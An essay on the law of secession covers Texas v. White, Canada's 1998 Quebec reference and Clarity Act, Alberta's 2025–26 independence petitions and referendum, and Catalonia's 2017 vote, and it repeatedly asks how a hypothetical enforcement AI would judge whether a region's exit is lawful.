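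In February 1867 Texas sued to recover the bonds and to stop the holders from collecting payment. It filed directly in the Supreme Court, which may hear a case from the start when a state sues citizens of other states. Only a state of the Union can sue this way. Chiles argued that Texas had changed its status by seceding and so had lost the right to sue. If he was correct, the court had no jurisdiction (authority to hear the case) and would have to dismiss it. The judges therefore had to decide whether Texas was a state before deciding who owned the bonds.

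Texas had left with far more support than M has. Its voters ratified the secession ordinance by 34,794 to 11,235, or about 76%. But the process had serious flaws. Sixty-one individuals had called the convention without legal authority, some areas held no election for delegates, and the convention sent representatives to the other seceding states before the voters had decided. Chief Justice Salmon Chase, who wrote for the majority, recounted several of these flaws but did not rest the decision on them. He held that the ordinance had no legal effect even though the regular legislature had later approved the convention and the voters had ratified the ordinance, so a better-run referendum would not have changed the result.

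Chase thought it "needless to discuss, at length" whether a state could withdraw for any cause it thought sufficient, so he argued the point briefly. He reasoned that the Union had grown out of the colonies' common origins and interests, that the Articles of Confederation had declared it perpetual, and that the Constitution was meant to make it more perfect. "What can be indissoluble if a perpetual Union, made more perfect, is not?" he asked. The states kept their separate existence and their right to govern themselves, so he said the Constitution provided for "an indestructible Union, composed of indestructible States". In his view, Texas became part of a political body when it joined in 1845, not just a party to an agreement, and it could leave only "through revolution, or through consent of the States".

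The ordinance was therefore "absolutely null", and so were the laws Texas had passed to carry it out. Chase supported this by arguing that if Texas had really left, its people would have become foreigners, and the war would have turned from the suppression of a rebellion into a conquest. His argument shows that the federal government had consistently acted as if secession were void, but Chiles could have replied that the government had been wrong.

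Chase still had to explain how Texas could have remained a state when for years it had no senators and could not have sued in a federal court. He distinguished a state, which is above all a people, from its government. The people of Texas remained bound by all their obligations to the Union, but their rights as members were suspended while a hostile government controlled them. After the war the United States had to help them restore a lawful government, because the Constitution guarantees every state a republican one. Three successive governors had approved the lawsuit, one appointed by the president, one elected and one appointed by a military commander. Chase found their approval sufficient without examining whether any of them held office lawfully.

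He also did not treat everything the Confederate government of Texas had done as void. It had been the only government in control, and people had married, inherited and bought land under it. The court held that acts "necessary to peace and good order" were generally valid even though the government was unlawful, while acts in support of the rebellion were not. The sale to White and Chiles helped the war effort, so it was void, and Texas won its claim to the bonds. Later buyers could not keep them either, because they had bought them after the date on which the United States could redeem them, and buyers of overdue bonds get no better title than the seller had.

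This gives limited legal effect to effectivity without accepting the exit. An AI applying the same approach to M would not infer that M's marriages and land transfers were void just because its exit was. It would need to classify M's acts one by one. A payment to a hospital would be much easier to classify than a payment to a police force that guards both the streets and the new border.

### Three ways to decide whether Texas was a state

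Justice Robert Grier dissented on every point. He thought the court should decide whether Texas was a state "as a political fact, not as a legal fiction", and he looked at how the federal government was treating it. Texas had no members in Congress and had taken no part in the recent presidential election. In an act of March 1867, Congress had called it a "rebel State" and placed it under military authority. Federal courts operated there, but they also operated in Dakota, a territory. Grier wrote that the question of whether Texas was *rightfully* out of the Union was not before the court.

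Grier also accused Texas of contradicting itself. Texas claimed that it had been a state throughout, which would let it sue, but that it had no authority to make contracts during the war, which would let it cancel one. Grier compared this to a plea of insanity. He described secession as "the sovereign act of a sovereign State", though an ill-advised one, and accepted that the war had decided the question against the right to secede.

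Justices Noah Swayne and Samuel Miller agreed with Grier that Texas could not sue in its present condition, but for a different reason. They thought Congress's treatment of Texas bound the court. They sided with the majority on who owned the bonds. The eight-member court split five to three on whether Texas could sue and seven to one on the ownership of the bonds.

None of the three dissenters held that a state may lawfully secede. They disagreed with Chase about what counts as a state for the purpose of a lawsuit, and about who decides. An AI judging M could reason from U's constitution as Chase did, look at how U's institutions actually treat M as Grier did, or follow U's legislature as Swayne and Miller did. In 1869 these methods gave different answers about the same state. Grier's method is the easiest to automate, because a system can check who sits in a parliament. But it fits the standing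 rule poorly, because M could leave in fact without leaving lawfully.

### How good was the reasoning?

*Texas v. White* has a weak central argument, which is that the Articles of Confederation created a perpetual union and the Constitution made it "more perfect". *The Rule of Recognition in Reconstruction*, a review of the legal historian Cynthia Nicoletti's book *Secession on Trial*, points to how the Constitution replaced the Articles. The Articles required every state to agree to an amendment, but the Constitution took effect once nine of the thirteen had ratified it. The supposedly perpetual union therefore ended through a procedure that broke its own rules. The phrase "more perfect Union" also comes from the preamble, which grants no powers and imposes no duties. Lincoln had used practically the same argument in his inaugural address, but the reviewer is readier to forgive it in a political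 speech than in a judgment. Buchanan had used it too, so by 1869 it was familiar Unionist rhetoric.

The objection shows that "perpetual" doesn't imply "indissoluble", but it doesn't establish a right to secede. Lincoln's point about contracts still applies, because anyone who regards the Constitution as an agreement among states must explain why one party may cancel it alone. Supporters of secession answered with the compact theory, which held that the states were like independent nations that had joined a treaty and could withdraw from it. The opposing theory held that the Union's powers came directly from the people and did not depend on each state's continued allegiance. Chase assumed this second theory more than he argued for it.

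Nicoletti's research suggests that lawyers at the time were not certain the Civil War had settled whether secession was lawful. After the war, federal prosecutors charged Jefferson Davis, the Confederate president, with treason. They feared that a jury in Richmond would acquit him on the ground that he owed the United States no allegiance once his home state, Mississippi, had seceded. His lawyer delayed the case, and it never went to trial. Many jurists also could not explain how a military victory could change a constitutional principle, and some worried that admitting it could would damage the rule of law.

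Other explanations also had problems. The constitutional amendments adopted after the war presuppose that secession was illegal. The Fourteenth, for example, voids debts incurred to aid "insurrection or rebellion". But Congress had refused to seat most of the defeated states' representatives and had made ratification a condition of their return to Congress. Some Republicans called those states conquered provinces, which justified military rule but implied that the states had left the Union.

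*The Rule of Recognition in Reconstruction* nevertheless defends the decision, though not its reasoning. The reviewer borrows Hart's idea of a rule of recognition, the practice by which officials identify what counts as law in their system. Before the war, that practice did not settle whether states could secede. The war settled the question, and the court's job was to put the new understanding into legal form. Such an opinion succeeds if officials and citizens accept it afterwards, even if it explains the past badly.

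This defence explains convincingly why *Texas v. White* is good law now. It is less convincing about 1861, because it implies that the ordinance was not clearly void when Texas adopted it. If an AI had been asked in February 1861 whether Texas was leaving lawfully, Chase's view implies that it should have answered no, while the reviewer's view implies that it should have said the law was indeterminate. On either view, an AI asked today can answer that a state cannot leave on its own authority.

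### What would count as consent?

Later courts have treated that much as settled. In *Kohlhaas v. State* (2006), the Alaska Supreme Court relied on *Texas v. White* when it upheld the state's refusal to certify a ballot initiative on Alaskan independence. It held that secession was clearly unconstitutional and therefore not a proper subject for an initiative. In 2022 the New Hampshire House of Representatives voted 323 to 13 against a proposed amendment to the state constitution that would have declared independence. The proposal did not require the other states' consent, so it would have conflicted with Chase's ruling.

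Chase's two exceptions, revolution and consent, remain unexplained. Revolution has no legal procedure, and a court that owes its authority to the old constitution can hardly specify in advance when a revolt against that constitution has succeeded. Consent seems easier to define in law, but nobody claimed that the other states had agreed to let Texas go, so the Supreme Court did not need to decide how many of them must agree or in what form.

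Lincoln's contract analogy suggests that secession would need the consent of every state, since every party must join in rescinding a contract. He was not consistent about this. In his inaugural address he also said that the people could set terms for the separation of the states if they chose, though they had given the president no authority to do so, and he mentioned their right to amend the Constitution. An amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose it and three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, to ratify it. Amendment is probably the safest route, because it could override any implied rule that the Union is permanent. Unlike a unanimity rule, it would also let a state leave even if twelve others objected.

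An ordinary act of Congress is a third possible form of consent. Congress admits new states by statute, so one could argue that it can release them the same way. Chase's wording counts against this, since he required the consent "of the States" and described admission as final. Suppose Congress passed an act releasing Texas, thirty state legislatures approved it, and the president ordered an enforcement AI not to interfere. Even if the AI knew every relevant fact, it could not tell from *Texas v. White*, the leading precedent, whether the states had consented.

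## What must a Canadian province do to leave, and who judges whether it has done it?

In 1998 the Supreme Court of Canada described how a province could leave, whereas Chief Justice Chase had not explained how a US state could obtain the other states' consent. A province needs a clear majority on a clear question, then negotiations, then a constitutional amendment. The court did not define "clear". In 2025 and 2026, Albertans litigated for more than a year over whether citizens could put a secession question on a ballot.

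### The 1998 opinion

Quebec voted narrowly against independence on 30 October 1995, by 50.58% to 49.42%, with 93.52% of registered electors taking part. The question was whether Quebec should become sovereign after offering Canada "a new economic and political partnership". If Yes had won, Quebec's government planned to pass a bill authorising the provincial legislature to proclaim Quebec a sovereign country. Justice Feasby (2025), in *Chief Electoral Officer of Alberta v Sylvestre*, gives these figures as background to his ruling on an Alberta independence petition.

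Eleven months after the vote, the federal government put three questions to the Supreme Court. It used a procedure called a reference, in which a government asks judges for an advisory opinion without suing anyone. The government asked whether Quebec could secede unilaterally under Canada's constitution, whether it could do so under international law, including the right of self-determination, and which law would prevail if the two conflicted.

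Quebec's government refused to take part, so the court appointed a lawyer to argue the other side. He objected that the questions were not fit for judges to answer. According to the official summary, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Judgment in Reference* (1998), the judges replied that they would only describe the legal framework for the choice and would leave the choice to Quebecers.

The written constitution does not mention secession, so the judges reasoned from four principles they found underlying it: federalism, democracy, constitutionalism and the rule of law, and respect for minorities. Those who claimed a right to secede relied mainly on democracy. The judges answered that democracy "means more than simple majority rule". Quebec and Canada as a whole each have a legitimate majority, and neither may simply overrule the other. Since 1867 the provinces had also built close economic and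 social ties that secession would put at risk. A vote to leave, "by however strong a majority", would therefore have no legal effect on its own.

The same principles limited the rest of Canada. Each participant in the federation may propose a constitutional change, and from this the judges inferred that the others must discuss any legitimate proposal. A clear majority for secession on a clear question would give it democratic legitimacy, so the federal government and the other provinces would have to negotiate. The law would not fix the outcome of the talks. Negotiators would have to address other provinces' interests and minority rights. Feasby notes that the judges accepted that the talks might fail but refused to speculate about what would happen then.

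This is a better argument than Chase's inference from the word "perpetual", because it explains why the union's members owe each other something, not only why one must stay. Its weakest step is the duty to negotiate. A right to propose something does not usually oblige anyone to bargain over it. A shareholder may put a motion to a company's annual meeting, for example, and the others may vote it down without discussion. Canada's amending rules set out who may start an amendment and who must approve it, but don't mention negotiation. An AI that searched the constitutional text wouldn't find the duty to negotiate or the ban on unilateral secession.

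The opinion also left open which amending procedure applies. Most amendments need the approval of the federal Parliament and of at least seven of the ten provinces, which together must have at least half the provinces' total population. A few subjects need every province's approval. If secession were one of them, Prince Edward Island, with well under 1% of Canada's population, could block it. Like the court in *Texas v. White*, the judges required other members' consent without deciding how many had to give it.

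On the second question, the judges held that international law lets a people secede if it is a colony or lives under foreign domination or exploitation. They added that a people "possibly" has the right if its state denies it any meaningful exercise of self-determination at home. That last ground comes close to remedial secession, the disputed doctrine that a people may secede when its state gravely abuses it or shuts it out of government. The judges did not need to decide whether the doctrine was good law, or even whether Quebecers were a "people", because none of the grounds applied to Quebec. Quebecers had full access to government, and a Quebecer had been prime minister for close to 40 of the previous 50 years. Because the judges had answered no to the first two questions, they did not need to answer the third.

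Feasby describes much of the opinion as *obiter dicta*, remarks that do not bind later courts. But the Supreme Court of Canada called the obligations it identified "binding obligations under the Constitution", and later courts and governments have worked within them. In Hart's terms, the opinion is probably law as much because officials accept it as because of its formal status.

### What the judges left to politicians

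The judges left it to "the political actors" to determine what counts as a clear majority on a clear question. They described clarity as a matter of quality as well as numbers, and gave no percentage. They also left the content and process of the negotiations to politicians, and said that courts would not supervise the political side of the talks. Quebec could therefore have a legal right to have Canada negotiate in good faith, but no judge to enforce it. The judges expected other pressure on governments, because one that ignored the four principles would weaken its legitimacy and its chances of winning other countries' support.

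The judges of Canada's Supreme Court declined to settle the matter because they thought only elected politicians could legitimately do so. Legal indeterminacy does not quite describe this situation, since Hart's judges have the authority to choose when the law runs out. An enforcement AI has no mandate from voters, so it has even less standing than a court to announce that 54% is a clear majority.

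Suppose U's constitution worked like Canada's. M's 54% on a 61% turnout might or might not be enough to oblige U to negotiate, and M's court and U's court could both have been wrong to rule on the exit before any talks. But the Canadian rules would help clarify what "withdrawing" means in the AI's standing rule. A province that has won a clear vote and is negotiating is pursuing secession lawfully, although it is still a province. If it abandoned the talks and declared independence, it would be acting unlawfully. The opinion does not discuss measures such as freezing accounts, but a government that froze a province's money the morning after the vote would struggle to show that it was negotiating in good faith.

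### The Clarity Act and Bill 99

Each side soon passed a law on what would count as clear. The federal Clarity Act became law in June 2000. When a provincial government publishes a referendum question on secession, the House of Commons has 30 days to decide whether the question is clear. The Act rules out questions that merely seek a mandate to negotiate or that obscure the choice by mixing secession with other possibilities, such as a partnership with Canada. The questions in both of Quebec's sovereignty referendums would have failed, because Quebec's government asked for a mandate to negotiate in 1980 and combined sovereignty with an offer of partnership in 1995.

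If a province votes to leave, the House decides whether the majority was clear. The Act sets no threshold but requires the House to consider the size of the majority, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant. The federal government may not negotiate secession unless the House has found both the question and the majority clear. No federal minister may propose the necessary amendment until the negotiators have addressed the division of assets and debts, any changes to borders, the rights and territorial claims of Aboriginal peoples, and the protection of minorities.

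Quebec's government introduced its own bill, known as Bill 99, two days after the federal one, and the provincial legislature passed it in December 2000. It declares that the Quebec people alone may decide how to exercise their right to choose their political status. It sets the threshold for winning a referendum at "fifty percent of the valid votes cast plus one". It also provides that no other parliament may constrain the Quebec people's democratic will to determine their future.

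The two laws seem to contradict each other. If 51% of Quebecers voted to leave, they would win under Bill 99, but the House of Commons could find that 51% was not a clear majority and forbid ministers to negotiate. In 2001 Keith Henderson, a former leader of a small party that defended English-speaking Quebecers, asked the courts to strike down the main sections of Bill 99, arguing that they claimed a power to secede unilaterally.

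The case took two decades. Quebec's Superior Court upheld the sections in 2018, and the Court of Appeal did the same in 2021 in *Henderson v Procureur général du Québec*. The judges read Bill 99 as consistent with the 1998 opinion. The 50%-plus-one rule determines which side wins a referendum under Quebec law. It does not allow Quebec to leave unilaterally, nor does it determine when the rest of Canada has to negotiate.

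That reading kept the statute valid by making it much less important. M's vote would easily pass Bill 99's test, but M would gain nothing from U by passing it. The reading also did not settle the political dispute. If Quebec voted narrowly to leave, its government could accurately announce that Yes had won, and the House of Commons could still refuse to treat the result as clear. The Parti Québécois, which called both earlier referendums, has campaigned in recent years on holding a third.

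Each law's weakness is that one party to the dispute decides. Quebec's legislature chose the lowest threshold that a majority vote allows. The House of Commons, most of whose members represent the rest of the country, may choose its threshold after seeing the result. This lets it take account of things nobody foresaw, which is the advantage Hart saw in leaving a rule open, but a province cannot know in advance what it has to achieve. Montenegro and Serbia avoided this problem by accepting a 55% threshold before the vote. The Clarity Act does not prevent Canadian governments from doing the same, although a later House might not feel bound by the agreed number.

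### Alberta's first petition

Alberta's dispute began well before any referendum had produced a majority. The province's Citizen Initiative Act of 2021 lets voters petition for a referendum, including on constitutional questions. A constitutional petition originally needed signatures from 20% of electors in at least two-thirds of electoral divisions. In 2025 the legislature lowered this to 10% of the votes cast at the last election, or 177,732 signatures. On 4 July 2025 Mitch Sylvestre, a supporter of independence, applied for a petition on whether the province "shall become a sovereign country and cease to be a province in Canada".

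The Act barred any proposal that contravened sections 1 to 35.1 of the Constitution Act, 1982, which contain the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms and guarantee Aboriginal and treaty rights. Alberta's chief electoral officer, Gordon McClure, had to check whether Sylvestre's proposal complied. He could have decided this himself, but he used his power under the Act to refer the question to the Court of King's Bench, the province's main trial court.

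Sylvestre and the Alberta government argued that the proposal could not contravene anybody's rights, because a vote would only record an opinion and independence would follow only after negotiations and a constitutional amendment. They added that a lawful constitutional amendment cannot contravene the constitution. Feasby pointed out that Sylvestre had chosen his wording expecting it to trigger negotiations under the Clarity Act, so he could hardly call the vote inconsequential. Independent lawyers assisting the court replied that if the argument about amendments were correct, every constitutional proposal would pass the legislature's test, and the test would have no effect.

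Feasby therefore assumed that independence had already happened and compared the result with the rights people hold now. On 5 December 2025 he ruled that independence would contravene Charter and treaty rights. Canada would decide whether Albertans kept their citizenship, voted in Canadian elections or could live and work in Canada, so their Charter rights to vote and to move around the country would no longer be secure. The Charter's other guarantees would also stop applying in Alberta, and nobody could know what would replace them.

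The treaty findings depend on Treaties 6, 7 and 8, which the Crown made with First Nations before Alberta was created and which cover most of the province. The treaties promise that First Nations may move across the treaty lands to hunt and to continue other parts of their traditional way of life. An independent Alberta would not be a party to these treaties, and First Nations would not have to accept it as one. A new international border would also cut through the treaty areas and some nations' traditional lands.

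The Charter finding is less informative than it sounds, because it follows almost automatically once a judge treats independence as an accomplished fact. A province that has left Canada is no longer under the Canadian constitution, so the same finding would apply to any secession, however generous the new state's bill of rights. Feasby acknowledged this and said he was not predicting that rights in an independent Alberta would be worse.

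The judge decided only that this petition failed a test in a provincial statute. He wrote that a province may constitutionally hold a referendum on independence, and that his ruling "does not conclude that the constitution prohibits anything". An AI that summarised the case as "Alberta's independence would violate the Charter" would be close to his own words, but could wrongly conclude from them that a court had found secession unlawful.

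### Bill 14 and the second petition

The day before Feasby ruled, Alberta's government introduced Bill 14 to change the test. The bill came into force on 11 December 2025. It removed both the requirement that proposals respect the constitutional sections and the officer's power to refer questions to the court. It also treated applications that had not yet led to a petition as never made, and let their sponsors file again on the same subject without paying a second fee.

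Sylvestre filed again the same day, with a reworded question on whether Alberta "should cease to be a part of Canada to become an independent state". The wording closely follows the Clarity Act's description of secession. McClure approved the application on 22 December and issued the petition on 2 January 2026. The Athabasca Chipewyan First Nation and three Blackfoot nations, the Siksika, the Piikani and the Blood Tribe, asked the Court of King's Bench to set his decision aside.

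Justice Shaina Leonard did so on 13 May 2026. The law professor Nigel Bankes sets out her three reasons in *When is a Citizen Initiative Petition a Dead Parrot?* The first was ordinary statutory interpretation. McClure had formally rejected Sylvestre's first application on 8 December, three days before Bill 14 took effect. Leonard held that the transitional rule covered pending applications, and that this one was no longer pending. The legislature could have revived rejected applications, but in her view it had not done so.

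Her second reason was that McClure had ignored Feasby's ruling. The Act no longer required him to test proposals against the constitution, but a judge had just found that a nearly identical proposal contravened treaty rights. Leonard thought no reasonable official could approve the new one without addressing that finding. Bankes reads this as a criticism of incomplete reasoning, not a ruling that the new question was unconstitutional.

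The third reason was the Crown's duty to consult. Canadian governments must consult Indigenous peoples when they know of an Aboriginal or treaty right and are considering an action that might harm it. The difficult question was whether an official who worked independently of the government could trigger its duty by approving a petition. Leonard held that he could, because the government would have to hold a referendum and implement the result if enough people signed. The government had consulted none of the nations, so it had breached its duty. The law firm Fasken's *Secession referendum halted* (2026) pointed out that this was the second time in six months that an Alberta judge had required consideration of treaty rights before a vote on independence could go ahead.

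Premier Danielle Smith called the ruling "anti-democratic", and her government and Sylvestre both appealed on 11 June. Sylvestre's group, Stay Free Alberta, also asked the Court of Appeal to suspend the ruling until the appeal is decided. At the hearing on 18 June, Justice Alice Woolley said that parts of the ruling made her uneasy. *Alberta judge concerned about parts of ruling that threw out separatist petition* (Farrell, 2026) reports that one of these was Leonard's interpretation of the 2025 amendments, which had explicitly allowed the group to reapply. CTV News' *Alberta separatists argue for stay of referendum petition court ruling* reports that she also observed that Leonard had not decided whether the Act or the question was constitutional. The separatists could therefore win the appeal on every point and later lose the case on constitutional grounds.

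On 29 June Woolley suspended part of the ruling. Officials could count and verify the signatures and publish the result, but they could not send the petition to the government. She reasoned that delaying the count would do harm that a later win on appeal could not undo. Public trust in the stored sheets would fade, and "people who signed the petition may move or die," she wrote in a passage that the radio station CKOM reproduced. A full suspension could have led to a referendum before the appeal judges had decided whether the petition was lawful.

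Officials began verifying the signatures on 6 July. Elections Alberta's *Citizen Initiative Petition Verification Completed, Results Announced* (2026) reported 222,597 verified signatures, an estimate based on contacting a random sample of signatories. That was 7.5% of the province's electors and about 45,000 more signatures than the petition needed. McClure declared the petition successful on 24 July, although a court had quashed the decision that created it. The petition had met the Act's signature requirement, but it could not force a referendum unless the appeal succeeded.

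### The vote of October 2026

After Leonard's ruling, Smith announced that the government would put its own question to Albertans on a ballot already planned for 19 October. She cited the ruling and the hundreds of thousands of people who had signed either Sylvestre's petition or a rival one for staying in Canada. Bankes had warned that a government question would probably be open to the same treaty objections as the petition.

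According to Elections Alberta's *Unofficial Results* (2026) page, voters chose whether Alberta should "remain a province of Canada" or the provincial government should "commence the legal process required under the Canadian Constitution", leading to "a binding provincial referendum on whether or not Alberta should separate from Canada". The two options on the ballot repeated these alternatives.

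*Alberta referendum official results* (Lavallee-Koenig, 2026) gives the official count as 1,556,316 votes to remain (74.9%) and 520,233 for the further referendum (25.1%). Support for the further referendum was much higher in some rural districts, reaching 45.2% in Drayton Valley–Devon. Turnout was 70.4%. *Final numbers in* (Farrell, 2026) reports that this was the highest in a provincewide vote since at least 1975.

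The result was clear enough that nobody had to decide what a majority the other way would have meant, which would have been difficult. The Clarity Act rejects questions that only seek a mandate to negotiate, and this one sought even less, a mandate to prepare another vote. Stay Free Alberta's lawyer, Jeff Rath, dismissed it as a "question to have a question". The ballot's use of the word "binding" is also puzzling. A second referendum might have bound Alberta's government to pursue secession, but under the 1998 opinion no provincial vote can bind the rest of Canada to accept it. An AI that took the ballot's wording literally would expect independence to follow from the second vote.

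The vote did not end the litigation. Naheed Nenshi, the leader of the opposition, urged the government to drop its appeal and said that Albertans might have to vote on separation again if the government won. Smith refused. She accepted that her government must consult First Nations in some areas, but argued that it has no such duty when citizens merely petition it to consider a policy. She said nobody would bother to collect 177,000 signatures if a court could stop a petition for months or years at that stage. Hunt (2026) reported her remarks in *‘We think there were errors made in law’* on 24 October, when the appeal was still undecided.

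### An official who was not a judge

McClure's position resembled an enforcement AI's more than any judge's did. He ran elections, and he had to decide whether a step towards secession was lawful before he could do the next part of his job. In July 2025 he used his power to refer that question to a court. The court didn't answer until December, but its decision included at least 15 pages on the arguments alone, and he could rely on it when he rejected the application. That same month the legislature removed both the constitutional test and his power to refer. He approved the second application within eleven days, and five months later a judge held that he had acted unreasonably.

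Leonard concluded that when the official made his second decision, he still had the legal authority to consider whether the duty to consult had arisen, and that Feasby's findings were part of the record in front of him. Deleting the constitutional test from his statute did not remove the treaty rights, which the constitution protects and a provincial legislature cannot repeal. An official might still sensibly have inferred from the deletion that he should stop asking about those rights, especially since Leonard herself found that the legislature wanted to speed up petitions and keep them from getting stuck in court.

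If the appeal judges accept Smith's argument about the duty to consult, McClure will have been right on that point. When he had to act, no court had ruled on whether a petition could trigger the duty, and judges may still disagree about it a year later. The enforcement AI would face the same problem if U's government deleted the standing rule the night before it ordered the freeze. The AI would no longer be instructed to ask whether M was leaving lawfully, but the same laws would still determine whether U could lawfully freeze M's accounts.

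McClure also gave no formal reasons for approving the second petition, so Leonard had to infer his reasoning. She inferred that he had applied the transitional rule, mainly because he had let Sylvestre's $500 fee for the first application count towards the second, which only that rule allowed. An AI could easily keep a better record. A court reviewing a freeze would need to know which law the AI had applied and which rulings it had considered, so the AI should record both.

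### Rights that neither government could give away

The 1998 opinion mostly describes a negotiation between Quebec and the rest of Canada. But in Alberta, First Nations relied on their own rights to win the case against both the petition's sponsor and the provincial government. Federal ministers could not have saved the petition by agreeing to it, because even if Canada and Alberta had settled every term of separation, they could not have released each other from the Crown's promises to First Nations.

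The same problem had come up in Quebec. Days before the 1995 referendum, the Cree of northern Quebec held their own vote, and about 96% opposed being taken out of Canada without their consent. Their Grand Council later took part in the Supreme Court case. Under the Clarity Act, the House of Commons must take account of formal statements by representatives of Aboriginal peoples when it judges a question, and the negotiators must address their claims, but the Act does not require their agreement.

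How far these rights go remains unclear. The duty to consult does not give First Nations a veto, and a government that had consulted properly could have defended its decision to proceed. Feasby left open whether a majority vote or a negotiated settlement could justify the contraventions he had found. But he said that after a vote for independence, both governments would have to meet First Nations. In an overview of the cases, CBA Alberta (2026), the provincial branch of the Canadian Bar Association, called secession's effect on section 35 rights "legally uncertain".

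An exit can therefore be unlawful even when an agreement has settled the dispute between M and U. Suppose a people within M has its own treaty with U that promises it free movement across what would become the border. M and U sign a separation agreement, and U orders its enforcement AI to close the border on the agreed date. The AI would have a record of both governments' consent, but closing the border could still breach the treaty.

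## Why did a clear court ruling not settle Catalonia's 2017 referendum?

Spain's constitution leaves less room for argument about secession than the US or Canadian constitution does. Article 2 bases the constitution on "the indissoluble unity of the Spanish Nation", though it also guarantees self-government to the "nationalities and regions" within it. Article 1 gives sovereignty to the Spanish people as a whole. The Constitutional Court, Spain's highest court on constitutional questions, told Catalonia's leaders several times that they could not hold an independence vote on their own authority. They held one anyway on 1 October 2017, and courts were still dealing with the consequences nine years later.

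### The right to decide

In January 2013 the Catalan parliament declared that the people of Catalonia were a sovereign political and legal subject with a "right to decide" their future. In March 2014 the Constitutional Court struck down the claim to sovereignty in judgment 42/2014, but let the right to decide stand as long as it meant a political aspiration and not a right of self-determination. Catalans could campaign for independence, and their parliament could propose a constitutional amendment to allow it, which the Spanish parliament would have to consider. The judges stressed that every part of the constitution can be amended, and cited the Canadian opinion of 1998 to support their view that a region cannot act unilaterally.

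A duty to consider a proposal is weaker than Canada's duty to negotiate. Two weeks after the judgment, the lower house of the Spanish parliament considered a Catalan request for the power to hold a referendum and rejected it by 299 votes to 47. Changing Article 2 requires a two-thirds majority in both houses, a general election, two-thirds majorities in both new houses and then a national referendum. Catalonia, with about a sixth of Spain's population, could not meet these requirements alone.

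Several Catalan scholars defend disobedience on the basis of this difficulty. *The Challenge of Catalan Secessionism to the European Model* (Hernández and Closa, 2022) summarises their argument and rejects it. The scholars argue that supporters of independence are a majority in Catalonia but a permanent minority in Spain, so the constitution gives them no legal route to independence. Hernández and Closa reply that strict amendment rules protect minorities and that Catalans helped to make Spain's rules. In 1978 about 91% of voters in the province of Barcelona approved the constitution on a turnout of 67.6%, or roughly 61% of registered voters. That is a strong mandate, but nobody younger than 56 in 2017 had been old enough to vote in 1978.

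Hernández and Closa also argue that Scotland and Quebec are poor comparisons, because British and Canadian law do not prohibit independence referendums and neither vote was unilateral. This contrast is weaker than they suggest, because Quebec's government called its votes without Canada's agreement, and the UK Supreme Court blocked a second Scottish referendum four months after their article appeared. The real difference is that the British parliament can authorise such a vote by ordinary law, whereas Spain's Constitutional Court held in a Basque case in 2008 that a question affecting the foundations of the constitution can go to voters only as the last step of an amendment. Some Spanish lawyers, including Francisco Rubio Llorente, a former vice-president of the court, thought the state could still authorise a consultative vote.

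### A law that claimed to prevail over the constitution

Pro-independence parties won 47.6% of the vote and a majority of seats in the 2015 Catalan election. On 6 September 2017, after most of the opposition had walked out, they passed Law 19/2017, the referendum law, by 72 votes to none with 11 abstentions. The law set the vote for 1 October. Under the law, if Yes votes outnumbered No votes, at any turnout, parliament would declare independence within two days of the official result.

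The law's preamble cited the two United Nations human rights covenants of 1966, under which "all peoples" have the right of self-determination. Spain had ratified both in 1977, so they were part of Spanish law. This is a proper legal argument, but the covenants do not define a people or specify that self-determination includes secession. Hernández and Closa hold that international law reserves the right for colonised peoples. The Canadian judges left open whether remedial secession might be lawful, but Catalans, like Quebecers, had their own government and voted in national elections.

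The law also provided that it would override any conflicting rule, including the Spanish constitution and Catalonia's Statute of Autonomy, the basic law of Catalan self-government. This is much harder to defend as a reading of existing law. The Catalan parliament got its power to legislate from the constitution and the Statute, so it could not free itself from them by passing a law. The law's supporters could answer that the parliament's authority came directly from the Catalan people, but the Constitutional Court had struck down that claim to sovereignty in 2014. The law was open to challenge even under Catalonia's own rules, since amending the Statute takes 90 of the parliament's 135 votes.

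The Constitutional Court suspended the law the next day. Suspension is automatic when the court admits a challenge by the Spanish government to a regional law and the government requests it. The court also warned named officials to block preparations for the vote. Its full ruling, judgment 114/2017, came on 17 October, sixteen days after the referendum. The judges held unanimously that the law violated the sovereignty of the Spanish people, the unity of the nation and the rules for amending the constitution. They also found that the Catalan majority had violated the opposition's rights by rushing the law through in a day, and that the right of self-determination in the covenants did not extend to secession from a state like Spain.

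An AI that looked up the law on the morning of the vote would therefore have found that the court had suspended but not yet annulled it. The difference hardly mattered for an official, because a suspended law gives no authority to hold a referendum. But it let the law's defenders say that no judge had yet answered their argument based on the covenants.

The court could also punish disobedience, because in 2015 the Spanish parliament had given it the power to fine officials and suspend them from office. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, did not find that this power breached European standards, but recommended reconsidering it because a court that enforces its own rulings may no longer seem neutral. In September 2017 the judges imposed fines of up to €12,000 a day on members of the referendum's electoral commission, who then stood down. Under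 the Catalan referendum law, the timetable for declaring independence started when the commission announced the result, but there was no longer a commission to announce it.

### The vote and direct rule

The Catalan government reported a turnout of 43%, with 90% voting Yes. Hernández and Closa calculate that about 38% of registered electors voted Yes, but doubt that the electoral roll was reliable. That share is still higher than the 33% of electors who chose to leave in M. Most opponents of independence stayed at home, so the 90% is poor evidence of what Catalans wanted. The turnout is also hard to interpret because police closures affected polling stations serving up to 770,000 people, by the Catalan government's estimate. In Catalonia, unlike in Montenegro, only the side that wanted to leave had agreed to the rule for winning.

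Spain had sent several thousand extra officers of the National Police and the Civil Guard, a militarised national force. They broke into polling stations to seize ballot boxes, and some beat voters with batons. The Catalan health department counted 1,066 people who needed medical attention. Spanish officials said this number was inflated because it included anxiety attacks and light bruises. The interior ministry said that 431 officers had been hurt, but its count also included bruises and scratches, and the ministry said only 39 of the officers needed immediate treatment. Whatever the correct totals, one man lost the sight of an eye to a rubber bullet, and Human Rights Watch documented excessive force at several polling stations.

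Carles Puigdemont, the Catalan president, told parliament on 10 October that the vote had given Catalonia a mandate for independence, then asked it to put off the effects so that talks could begin, but none followed. On 27 October parliament approved a declaration of independence by 70 votes to 10, with most of the opposition absent again. The same day the Spanish Senate approved direct rule under Article 155 of the constitution, which allows "necessary measures" against a region that disobeys the constitution or seriously harms Spain's general interest. Prime Minister Mariano Rajoy dismissed the Catalan government, dissolved its parliament and called an election. No state recognised the new republic, and Catalan civil servants went on working under ministers in Madrid, so it never had effectivity, meaning actual control of the territory.

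Article 155 is the kind of clause President Buchanan looked for in the US Constitution and could not find. The Spanish government had also come close to the freeze in M's case in September, when its finance ministry took over most of the Catalan government's payments to keep public money away from the referendum. An enforcement AI in Spain could have named a law behind such an order fairly easily, but it would have found it harder to say how far Article 155's "necessary measures" go. Lawyers disagreed about whether they included dismissing an elected government, and the Constitutional Court did not confirm that they did until July 2019.

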